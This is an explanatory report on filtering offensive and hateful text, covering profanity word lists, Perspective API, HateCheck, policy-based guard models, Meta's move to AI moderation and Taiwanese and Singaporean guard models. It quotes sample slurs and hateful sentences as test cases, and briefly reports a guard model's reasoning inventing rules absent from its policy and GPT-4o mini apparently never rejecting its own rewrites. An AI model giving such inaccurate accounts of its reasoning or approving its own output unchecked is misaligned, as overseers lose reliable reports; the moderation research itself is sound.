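| "Scunthorpe" | The obscenity inside the name | Wrongly rejects | Passes |
| "classic watches" | ass | Wrongly rejects | Passes |
| "the erection of a garage" | erection | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly rejects |
| "Dick Whittington" | dick | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly rejects |
| "summa cum laude" | cum | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly rejects |
| An insult in a plural form that is not on the list | The singular | Rejects | Misses |

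Whole-word matching prevents only the errors that come from finding a listed word inside a longer one. It still rejects a health leaflet that names a part of the body, or a news report that quotes an insult to condemn it. A slur that Black Americans have reclaimed gives less offence from a Black speaker than from a white one, but the filter treats both uses the same.

Some words are offensive in one language and harmless in another. "Cum" is Latin for "with", but in 2018 an American supermarket's ordering system censored it on a graduation cake, which read "Summa --- Laude". A word can also have both offensive and harmless meanings in the same language. The Dutch insult "zak" is also the ordinary word for a bag. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a Dutch language model, nevertheless dropped every document containing the word, though it acknowledged the ambiguity and planned to add other measures,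 such as automatic classification.

Whole-word matching also misses plurals that aren't on the list and German compounds that contain a listed word but aren't listed themselves. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program must first work out where each word begins and ends.

### A list made for a search box

The list behind C4 came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Its staff chose words by asking what they would not want to suggest that people look at, and they admitted that the answers were subjective. That test makes sense for a search box, where leaving out a suggestion does little harm, but a word that makes a poor search suggestion can still be acceptable in an article.

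The list covers 28 languages, including Klingon. Sightengine, a company that sells content moderation, counts 403 English entries and says most concern sex and almost none concern hate speech.

One of C4's creators explained the choice of list in an interview for Orr (2023), *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. None of the nine engineers on the project was responsible for data quality, and they were reluctant to decide for themselves what counted as acceptable web content. Google would not have let them publish their own list anyway. The creator considered the ready-made list "the best bad option". The filter removed any page containing any word on the list, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced C4.

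In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured the word list's effect by producing C4 with and without it. Filtering with the list reduced the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, a loss of less than 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

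Long pages are more likely to fail a rule that allows no matches at all. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is a harmless match, and that these matches occur independently. An acceptable text of n words then passes with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

The chance that a draft passes the word list is 98% for a 200-word festival description, 87% for a 1,400-word article and 61% for a 5,000-word chapter. An organisation that tests its list only on short drafts will underestimate how many long ones the list will reject.

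### What the C4 filter removed

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. Most of the removed text was therefore not pornography, even though sexual terms dominate the list. Some of the other 69% may still have been rightly removed, since a page about politics can be abusive.

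The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of reference to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each one, they calculated its pointwise mutual information with removal,

log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))].

The result is above zero if the filter removes pages with that reference more often than average. It was highest for words about sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual".

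When the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. With so few pages, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. By this count, most of the removed pages contained sexual or offensive material, but many of the others discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. C4's code would have rejected the phrase "same-sex marriage" because "sex" was on the list and the code treated a hyphen as the edge of a word.

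Dodge and colleagues also compared dialects, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The model estimated the probability that a page was in each of four varieties of English, and the researchers assigned the page to the most likely one.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

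After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's pages, or roughly 260,000, were in African American English. The removal rates for each dialect are not false rejection rates, because the researchers did not report how many of the removed pages were offensive in each dialect. The model used to identify dialects was also trained on tweets and may misjudge longer web pages. Still, removal rates differed so widely between dialects that a publisher whose drafts include dialogue in the most heavily filtered ones should measure false rejections for them separately. Dodge and colleagues advised against using profanity word lists to build corpora from the web.

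Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested the same list on sentences naming people with entries in a public database, taken from an August 2024 web crawl. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Part of the gap reflects real sexual content, since the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor.

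"Dick" was among the list's five most frequent matches. The sentences were chosen because they name people, so many of these matches probably referred to men called Dick. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried a second list, made for detecting hate speech, and one of its most frequent matches was "married to".

### What the list missed

Despite these rejections, C4 still contained offensive text. Orr cites a Washington Post investigation that found more than 72,000 uses of "swastika", which was on the list. Some could have survived because the pattern in the filter's code required a character before the listed word, so it missed a word at the very start of a line. It also missed "swastikas" if the list had only the singular.

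People can evade a filter by misspelling a word, replacing letters with symbols or breaking the word up with punctuation. Normalisation reverses the substitutions its programmers expected, but writers then find others. A language model is unlikely to disguise a word unless its prompt or source material does, so this is probably a smaller problem for a publisher's drafts than for forum posts.

Hostile text made of ordinary words is harder to catch. The sentence "Families like that should not be allowed to live near our children" contains no word that a list could sensibly ban, because banning "families" or "children" would make the filter useless. Dodge and colleagues give innuendo and microaggressions (subtle everyday slights) as further examples. In a news release about offensive chatbots, UC San Diego points out that words can be harmless alone and offensive in combination.

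### Filtering training data in 2025 and 2026

Some recent projects search web addresses for banned words instead of searching the text of the pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a corpus that began with 252.6 billion web documents. The developers removed about 1% of them because their addresses contained banned words or parts of words. *FineWeb2* (2025) also used a blocklist of web addresses to remove adult content. An address filter keeps a medical article on a respectable site even if the article contains many banned words.

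*FLUX* (2026) applied three lists to web addresses, each with a different rule. In a test on part of a 2025 crawl, a strict list removed 343 documents. A second list, which rejected any address containing a listed string anywhere, removed 2,545. The third, for weaker evidence, required at least two matches and removed 396. Matching substrings in addresses can repeat the Scunthorpe error. In 2004, many schools and libraries blocked a children's history site called RomansInSussex because its address contained "sex".

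A generated draft has no web address, so a publisher has to judge the text itself. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, still used Shutterstock's list on page text for a German language model, but they removed a document only if listed words made up more than 0.5% of it. A 1,000-word article could therefore contain five listed words and be kept. This prevents a long document from being removed over one stray match, but it would be the wrong rule for a product in which a single slur is unacceptable.

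Other projects use a classifier to score toxicity. The data-preparation toolkit *CuratorKIT* (2026) accepts texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. It can send texts that score in between to a language model for a second check. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) moved documents with high toxicity scores out of its Portuguese corpus and into a separate collection, where other researchers can still study them.

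Replacing a word list with a classifier does not guarantee fewer false rejections. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) checked 975 web documents that a safety classifier had put in its most severe category. It confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical mistakes included source code, spam, chemical safety sheets and pages with words related to piracy.

### Where a word list is still useful

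Checking a draft against a word list takes little computing time, so the list can remove some drafts before a slower model processes them. Gold and colleagues put their rule-based filters first for this reason. A list is also predictable. An editor can see which word caused a rejection, and a programmer can test that a listed spelling never gets through, which is harder to establish for a classifier.

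China's national standard requires a keyword library. Automatic rejection works best for terms that are never acceptable in a given product, and Duolingo limits its list to such terms. For other words, whether to reject a draft automatically depends on how often drafts containing the word are faulty. A children's exam containing a slur is almost always faulty, but a health publisher's draft containing "sex" almost never is.

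Ambiguous words can instead trigger a human review. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports social media moderators, suggests using lists to trigger such reviews or to hold new usernames until someone approves them. A username offers little context to judge, and a person whose choice is wrongly rejected can usually pick another. GitHub hosts a record of other uses of Shutterstock's list, including in a tool that flags profanity in changes to place names on OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map.

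Any list also needs maintenance. Hugging Face's *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor to Shutterstock's list, says the original is no longer maintained. It combines many older lists and has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, but says native speakers still need to review them. Until they do, a publisher that adopts the list could easily repeat the "zak" mistake in languages that none of its staff can read.

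Regenerating a text is a poor solution when a word list has wrongly rejected it. A leaflet on sexual health needs the word "sex", so new drafts will keep failing until one avoids the word, and that draft may be too vague to help the reader.

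## Hate speech classifiers: Perspective API and the guard models that followed

A word list misses hostility expressed in ordinary words, and it rejects a listed word even in a sentence that condemns it. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can in principle take the rest of the sentence into account. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the best-known classifier for almost a decade, but it closes at the end of 2026. Newer guard models judge a text against a written policy, which an organisation can change without training a new model.

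### Ratings, a score and a threshold

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after a joint project with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. People rated comments for toxicity, and a model learned to predict their ratings. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. For each text, the model returned a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with separate scores for categories such as threats, insults and attacks on identity. Users chose their own threshold for acting on a score.

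*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the New York Times. It answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages.

The review also distinguishes toxicity from hate speech. "This hotel's breakfast was a disgrace and so is its owner" is rude but attacks no religious or ethnic group, while "People of that faith make unreliable tenants" is hateful despite its polite tone. The review also reports that the raters' instructions were looser than the public definition of toxicity. Raters could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, but the definition required both.

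Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. That is roughly 80 words, so more than half of a 200-word festival description would have been left unscored. Jigsaw also calibrated the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score was not the true probability that an ordinary draft was toxic.

Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without telling users. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. A publisher that kept its threshold fixed could have unknowingly started passing drafts it would previously have rejected.

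Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study them.

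Some replacements have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, a free downloadable classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service lets users request the latest model by a name that stays the same when the model changes. An organisation that relies on such a service can detect changes by regularly rescoring a fixed set of labelled drafts.

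### Dialect bias and the HateCheck tests

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two large collections of tweets that researchers used to train classifiers. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English and found that people had more often labeled tweets in that dialect offensive or abusive. Classifiers trained on the collections learned the pattern, and one flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive. On tweets from outside the collections, the classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in the dialect, or by self-identified African Americans, as to flag the rest.

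Perspective had the same problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and the equivalent "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. In another experiment, Sap and colleagues told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those raters labelled fewer tweets in African American English as offensive. This suggests that part of the bias came from raters not knowing the writer's dialect.

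Errors also varied between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A single threshold would have been too strict for some speakers and too lenient for others.

In 2021, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published *HateCheck*, which tests classifiers on specific kinds of sentence instead of giving one overall score. It has 3,728 short cases in 29 categories. Eighteen categories cover different forms of hate, such as threats and slurs, and the other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate. The researchers wrote many cases as templates and inserted the names of seven target groups, so they could see whether a classifier detected hate against some groups more reliably than others.

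Perspective did poorly on counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate. At a threshold of 0.5 on its identity-attack score, it wrongly flagged more than four in five cases in which the writer quoted or mentioned hate speech to denounce it.

| Text | Purpose | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are vermin." | Attack | None, as rejection is correct |
| "Calling immigrants vermin is shameful." | Counter-speech | False rejection |
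| "The 1930s poster read: 'Immigrants are vermin.'" | Quotation in a history lesson | False rejection |
| "Immigrants are not vermin." | Negation | False rejection |
| "Since those families moved in, we count the spoons." | Implicit hostility | Miss |

A classifier learns which features of a text usually go with a toxic label. In its training examples, a group's name next to "vermin" will nearly always have been part of an attack. Quotation marks and the word "not" appear in all sorts of comments, so they may do little to lower the score. The sentence about spoons may score too low, because none of its words is hostile and a reader has to infer that the writer is accusing the families of theft.

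These weaknesses cause problems for publishers of machine-written text. Language models trained to avoid slurs are probably more likely to produce a subtle stereotype than an open insult, and classifiers are worst at catching subtle stereotypes. Classifiers also tend to reject lessons about racism or bullying, which often have to quote the language they criticise.

### Guard models that apply a written policy

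OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two guard models that anyone can download. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model gives a verdict with its reasoning. A traditional classifier instead learns the rules from thousands of examples labelled by people, so changing the rules means labelling new examples and retraining. With a guard model like these, a history publisher could add the sentence "Allow quoted insults if the text identifies the source and does not endorse them" and test the new policy the same day.

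The reasoning can help an editor see why the model rejected a draft, but it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content, even rules that do not match the supplied policy.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal guard model scored 52.2%. The scores look low partly because the test is strict. If errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

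OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its guard models, which need far more computing power. Internally, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which texts a guard model examines, and in some recent launches this kind of checking has taken up to 16% of total computing power.

Smaller guard models may reduce the cost. *Shieldstral* (2026) introduces one with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It turns every rule into a yes-or-no question about the content, and it matches or beats models nearly seven times its size on text safety tests.

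A guard model can accept a policy and still apply it poorly. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes how administrators can give Meta's Llama Guard a new rule, such as a ban on mentioning cryptocurrencies, without retraining it. But in a test on posts from the social network Bluesky, Llama Guard did far worse than the general model it was built from, with an F1 score of 0.14 against 0.44. Supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

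### Accuracy, false rejections, cost and languages

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, comparing policy-reading models with the moderation system Bluesky uses, which combines automated classifiers with human moderators. The researchers collected 4,000 posts. Two of them labelled every post independently, and a third settled disagreements.

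They drew 1,000 of the posts at random from everything published on the site and judged 2.7% of these unsafe. Each model received Bluesky's policy and the detailed rules of its main automated classifier. The last column of the table is estimated from the published precision and recall.

| System | Precision | Recall | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 1–2% |
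| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 2–3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 3–4% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0% |

The language models caught about five times as many unsafe posts as Bluesky's system, but they also flagged some safe posts, which Bluesky's system did not. Which result is better depends on how much harm comes from missing an unsafe post and from flagging a safe one. The random sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so the recall figures could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. The test also covered images and every kind of harm, including pornography, so its results are not specific to hate speech.

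Another 1,000 posts came from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies. These are probably closer to a publisher's drafts than random posts are. None of the systems in the main comparison flagged any of them, which suggests a false rejection rate below about 0.3% on such text. The researchers found no unsafe posts in this group, so it can't be used to measure how often the systems miss unsafe text.

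Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a policy that only listed forbidden categories roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Supplying past moderation decisions instead of rules worked about as well, but made the downloadable models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost of the commercial ones.

With the full policy, checking all 4,000 posts cost $49 with Gemini 3.5 and up to $63 with GPT-5.6, or one to two cents a post. Gemma 4, which an organisation can run on its own computers, processed about 49 text-and-image posts per minute. These costs are small compared with the cost of an editor's time for a publisher with a few thousand drafts a month, but not for a social network with a billion posts.

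*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares trained classifiers with general language models on hateful text only, using four English collections. The language models received a short definition of hate speech instead of a long policy.

| System | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | General language model | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General language model | 80.8% |
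| Claude Opus 4.6 | General language model | 78.6% |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 78.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Trained classifier | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 74.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Trained classifier | 73.6% |

The best trained classifiers had average F1 scores within three points of the best language models. They were also much faster: DeBERTa-v3, which the researchers trained themselves, checked 520 texts a second on one graphics processor, about 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 in their tests. But an average F1 does not show how many acceptable texts each system rejected. The researchers also removed posts labelled offensive but not hateful, which are among the easiest to reject by mistake, so the scores probably overstate the performance of every system in the table.

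Language models that adapt quickly to a new rule can still miss new forms of hate. On a separate dataset about recent events, DeepSeek V4 Flash had an F1 of 82.8% for anti-Asian hate but 2.5% for rhetoric around the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 540 generated examples covering the new topics, which raised its overall F1 from 61.0% to 76.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best commercial model. Retraining can therefore also be quick, but someone must first notice what the classifier is missing.

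There is much less evidence about how well guard models work in different languages. OpenAI published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but the tests measured how well it answers exam questions, not how well it classifies content. Developers in some countries have trained guard models for their own languages. Any organisation publishing in several languages needs a labelled test set for each one.

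### Checking text that a language model wrote

Classifiers can perform very differently on human-written and machine-written text. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of about 85% on hateful and harmless texts from language models, but only about 56% on one collection of social media posts. The generated texts may have been easier to classify because some models write formulaic hate speech. Even on the generated texts, its F1 ranged from 63.5% for texts about straight people to 92.8% for texts about Christians.

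Those texts came from prompts designed to produce hate speech, so they are weak evidence about faults that appear by accident in a travel guide or an exam question. The base rate of hate speech also depends on the model that writes the text. For *PersonaHate*, researchers asked eight models to write a character's private views, positive or negative, about one of 34 groups. The judges labelled 3.6% of GPT-4o mini's texts and 18.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's as hateful. Ordinary prompts should produce much less hate, but a publisher that changes its model should still remeasure the base rate.

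Some pipelines also ask a language model to rewrite hateful text and then check the result. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini for both jobs to create ParaDeHate, a set of hateful posts paired with harmless versions. The model refused to rewrite 4,103 of 11,905 posts. A different prompt produced rewrites for 474 of these, bringing the total to 8,276 pairs. That is every post the model rewrote, so it apparently never rejected one of its own rewrites for being toxic or changing the meaning.

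A pipeline needs a rule for when a model refuses to classify a text, because a refusal is neither a pass nor a rejection. Sending the text to a person is safer than treating the refusal as approval.

Rewriting toxic text can also change its meaning. Before creating ParaDeHate, Yuan and colleagues trained one model on GPT-4o mini's rewrites of toxic text and another on rewrites by people. The model trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites produced slightly less toxic text but scored 0.70 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.85 for the other model. A check for toxicity alone would have ranked it higher despite its greater loss of meaning.

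### What agreement between judges can show

In that earlier experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's toxicity verdicts with those of a trained classifier. The agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two judges each call 10% of texts toxic. By chance alone, they would agree on 82% of all the texts, because they would both pass 81% and both reject 1%. A kappa of 0.72 would then mean that they agreed on about 95%.

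But the comparison used no human labels, so it cannot show how often either model was right. If both passed the sentence about counting spoons, their agreement would rise. The classifier was a version of Detoxify trained on Jigsaw's data, and the researchers set its threshold at 0.9 after looking at examples. The 0.72 figure shows that GPT-4o mini could largely reproduce that classifier's decisions, perhaps including some of its mistakes.

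Zhang and colleagues used four general language models and two moderation tools to label 791,283 generated texts as hateful or not. To choose a voting rule, they first ran all six on 14,385 social media posts that people had labelled.

| Rule for calling a post hateful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 71.8% | 95.1% |
| At least four of six judges | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| At least five of six judges | 81.8% | 79.1% |
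| All six judges | 85.2% | 30.7% |

The rule they chose, which required four of the six votes, was right on 82.6% of posts, compared with 81.7% for Gemini alone, so the five extra judges added less than one percentage point. By calculation from the published figures, the single judges wrongly flagged between roughly 22% and 47% of the harmless posts, and the vote about 24%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have wrongly flagged about 9%. All six were wrong together on about 4% of harmless posts, around 40 times the rate expected from independent errors.

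Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. If six different systems all classify a post as hateful but a human labeled it not hateful, the label is worth rechecking. But shared errors are also expected from systems that learned from similar text and have the same weaknesses, as Kohli found with nine language models on a different task.

The researchers then asked three people to label 400 of the generated texts. The six judges' vote matched the human majority on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.727. All three people agreed on 281 texts, and the judges' vote matched theirs on 276 of these (98%). On the other 119, it matched the majority about 72 times (61%), which is only a little better than chance.

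The average kappa between pairs of human labellers was only 0.411. This does not mean the models judge hate speech better than people do, because the majority label of three people is steadier than any one person's label and therefore easier to agree with.

When judges disagree about a text, a publisher has a useful reason to escalate it. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly if one of the judges wrote the text. Four of the six judges in *PersonaHate* were also among the eight generators. A publisher could find faults that all the judges miss by mixing in texts with known faults, as Duolingo could do with its reviewers. Those texts would need to include implicit hostility, written or checked by people from the groups it targets.

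### Meta's move from human reviewers to AI

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing many of its human moderators with language models. Wrongly rejecting a post can silence a user, whereas a publisher can usually replace a rejected AI draft. But the dispute over whether the models make fewer errors than the people they replace is also relevant to publishers.

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it planned to use more advanced AI systems and fewer outside contractors. Meta reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as whether to grant appeals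 against disabled accounts.

Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that language models had taken over about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the training material included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. A model trained on these decisions may also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

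Meta says that in its latest tests, its AI moderation systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove acceptable posts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that users could often appeal against a wrongful ban only through more AI.

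Several prominent errors followed in the autumn. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. In Brazil, Meta's automatic translation mistranslated a comment calling a presidential candidate a future prisoner as one calling him a future president. These cases show that automated mistakes can matter a great deal, but they don't test Meta's claim, because Meta attributed the suspension to its network security systems and translation is a different task from moderation. A few errors also can't show whether people would have made more of them.

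Both sides could be right, because an average can hide a decline in some languages. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while the AI gets 7.5% wrong in the languages that make up 80% of the test and 13.5% wrong in the rest. The AI's overall error rate is then 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, even though its error rate in the second group is 35% higher than the human rate.

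Meta also gives its 13% figure without the original error rate or the number of mistakes that were wrongful removals. If violations are rare, a system that finds 10% more of them could also remove many more acceptable posts.

A fair test would take a random sample of posts in each language, including posts that nobody reported and Meta left up. The AI and ordinary reviewers would judge the same posts separately. Independent native speakers who hadn't seen either verdict would then decide which posts broke the rules, and Meta would publish false rejections and misses for each language and type of violation. Appeals can't replace this sample, because many people never appeal and an AI may decide the appeals of those who do.

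If people and the AI were tested on separate sets of posts, each set would need about 8,000 posts per language to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7%. Using the same posts for both could reduce that number. A much smaller sample would be enough to detect a large increase in errors, such as employees describe in languages other than English. Wallace notes that in October the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how they test their automated systems.

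## Cultural checks: guard models built for Taiwan and Singapore

A guard model trained mostly on American English can miss an insult that readers in Taipei would recognise. A cultural check may look for local slurs and taboos, stereotypes, or content that only some readers can follow, and each requires different knowledge.

Detecting slurs and taboos requires knowledge of current local vocabulary. In Singapore, "CECA" is the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India, but some people use it as an insult for Indian immigrants. Stereotypes often contain no offensive word, so detecting them requires knowledge of what people say about a group. In Taiwan, "You're so Hakka" can mean that someone is stingy, although "Hakka" is the name of an ethnic group. Content can also be hard for some readers to follow without offending anyone. For example, an exam passage about skiing can be harder for a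 student who has never seen snow. Detecting this problem requires knowledge of what different readers are likely to have experienced.

### Breeze Guard and the Taiwan Safety Benchmark

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, present a guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin and a test for it. Most of them work at MediaTek Research, part of a Taiwanese chip company. The test, TS-Bench, has 400 short texts chosen by people. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless but deliberately resemble the harmful ones. One harmful text warns that eating shrimp with lemon juice produces arsenic, a common rumour in Taiwan, and its harmless partner explains that this is false. In another pair, both texts describe a woman who smokes, drinks and has tattoos, but one calls this indecent and the other calls it full of personality.

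The training data came mostly from a language model. Experts first wrote harmful examples for six risk categories, harmless counterparts, and a guide to the boundaries of each category. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then generated more than 12,000 variations from templates that mentioned local shops, institutions and ways of speaking. The researchers chose Gemini partly because several other models refused to write harmful text. They also varied names, sums of money and emojis so that the guard model would not just memorise a few scripts.

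Another model gave each text a provisional label and a confidence score. Software removed near-duplicates, contradictory labels and low-confidence texts, and annotators then checked the labels and realism of a large part of what remained. Removing low-confidence texts first leaves annotators with less to check, but it probably also removes some of the borderline cases that are most useful for training a cultural check.

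The researchers compared Breeze Guard with one general guard model of the same size, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. Breeze Guard can give its verdict alone or write out its reasoning first. The table shows F1 scores.

| Category | Example of a harmful text | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard, with reasoning | Breeze Guard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | A fake notice from the shopping site Shopee, with a link for "verifying" an account | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
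| Unlawful financial advice | An offer of three free "hot stocks" from an investment teacher | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Health misinformation | The rumour about shrimp and lemon juice | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gender discrimination | A list of the supposed faults of Taiwanese women | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Hatred of ethnic and social groups | "You're so Hakka", said to someone who is haggling | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
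| Political manipulation | Calling a party's supporters the "Green Taliban" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| All | | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Breeze Guard's biggest gains were on scams and financial advice, where the harmful texts are often polite. A publisher's drafts are unlikely to contain scams such as fake Shopee notices. The two models were level on gender discrimination, and Breeze Guard gained between 0.07 and 0.12 on hatred of groups. The overall score therefore overstates how much Breeze Guard would help an organisation that wants to find slurs and stereotypes. Granite Guardian had a perfect score on Taiwan's political insults, which Hsu and colleagues had expected international models to miss.

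Some of the test pairs may also be easier than they look. The harmless partner of the Hakka remark says only that people's spending habits differ, without mentioning the Hakka, and the harmless political text doesn't contain "Green Taliban". A word list with those two terms would have classified both pairs correctly. The shrimp pair is a better test of understanding because both texts mention shrimp, lemon juice and arsenic.

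According to the researchers, a guard model's judgement depends on cultural knowledge from its original training, and later safety training mainly teaches it the boundary between safe and unsafe text. So they built Breeze Guard on Breeze 2, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training on Traditional Chinese text. As evidence, they gave two prompts to Breeze 2 and to IBM's general chat model, Granite 3.3. The IBM model judged the Hakka remark harmless and treated a sentence expressing disgust at "Xi-Han-Er", a local term for people with intellectual disabilities, as an ordinary personal complaint. Breeze 2 recognised the prejudice in both.

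Two prompts are too few to support a general claim, and both went to chat models without this kind of safety training. A stronger test would train Granite on the same 12,000 examples and see whether the gap remained. It is also unclear whether Granite Guardian did badly on scams because it lacked information about Taiwan. It may have learned to detect hateful language and dangerous requests but not deceptive messages. If it also missed an English version of the Shopee notice that named Amazon instead, a lack of local knowledge would not be the main problem.

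Breeze Guard did worse than IBM's Granite Guardian on two English test sets. On ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a chatbot, Breeze Guard's F1 was 0.49 with reasoning and 0.39 without, while Granite Guardian's was 0.65. On the other set, the gap was 0.04 to 0.05. A publisher with editions in Mandarin and English would need a separate model for its English drafts.

The local model also flags some harmless local content. In early user tests, it flagged reminders to pay into Taiwan's National Pension, apparently because they resemble a scammer's demand for money. It sometimes flagged genuine job referrals and compliments about social groups too.

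Hsu and colleagues do not give a false rejection rate, and the F1 score is consistent with a wide range of rates. On 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts, an F1 of 0.86 could mean that the model caught 80% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, or that it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 19%. The researchers describe recall as high and list fewer false positives as a goal, which suggests something closer to the second pair of figures.

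### Singapore's LionGuard

Many Singaporeans speak Singlish, a form of English mixed with Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien. General classifiers often flag the Singlish phrase "jump down MRT track" as a sign of self-harm, although people say it to express frustration (the MRT is the city's metro). They also miss insults. In examples from *LionGuard* (2024), which introduced a classifier for Singlish, OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and Llama Guard all passed a comment that addressed people as "CECA dogs". The Singlish classifier caught it, but missed a comment that called Malaysian residents leeches for turning down citizenship. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard caught that one, perhaps because "leeches" is an ordinary English insult.

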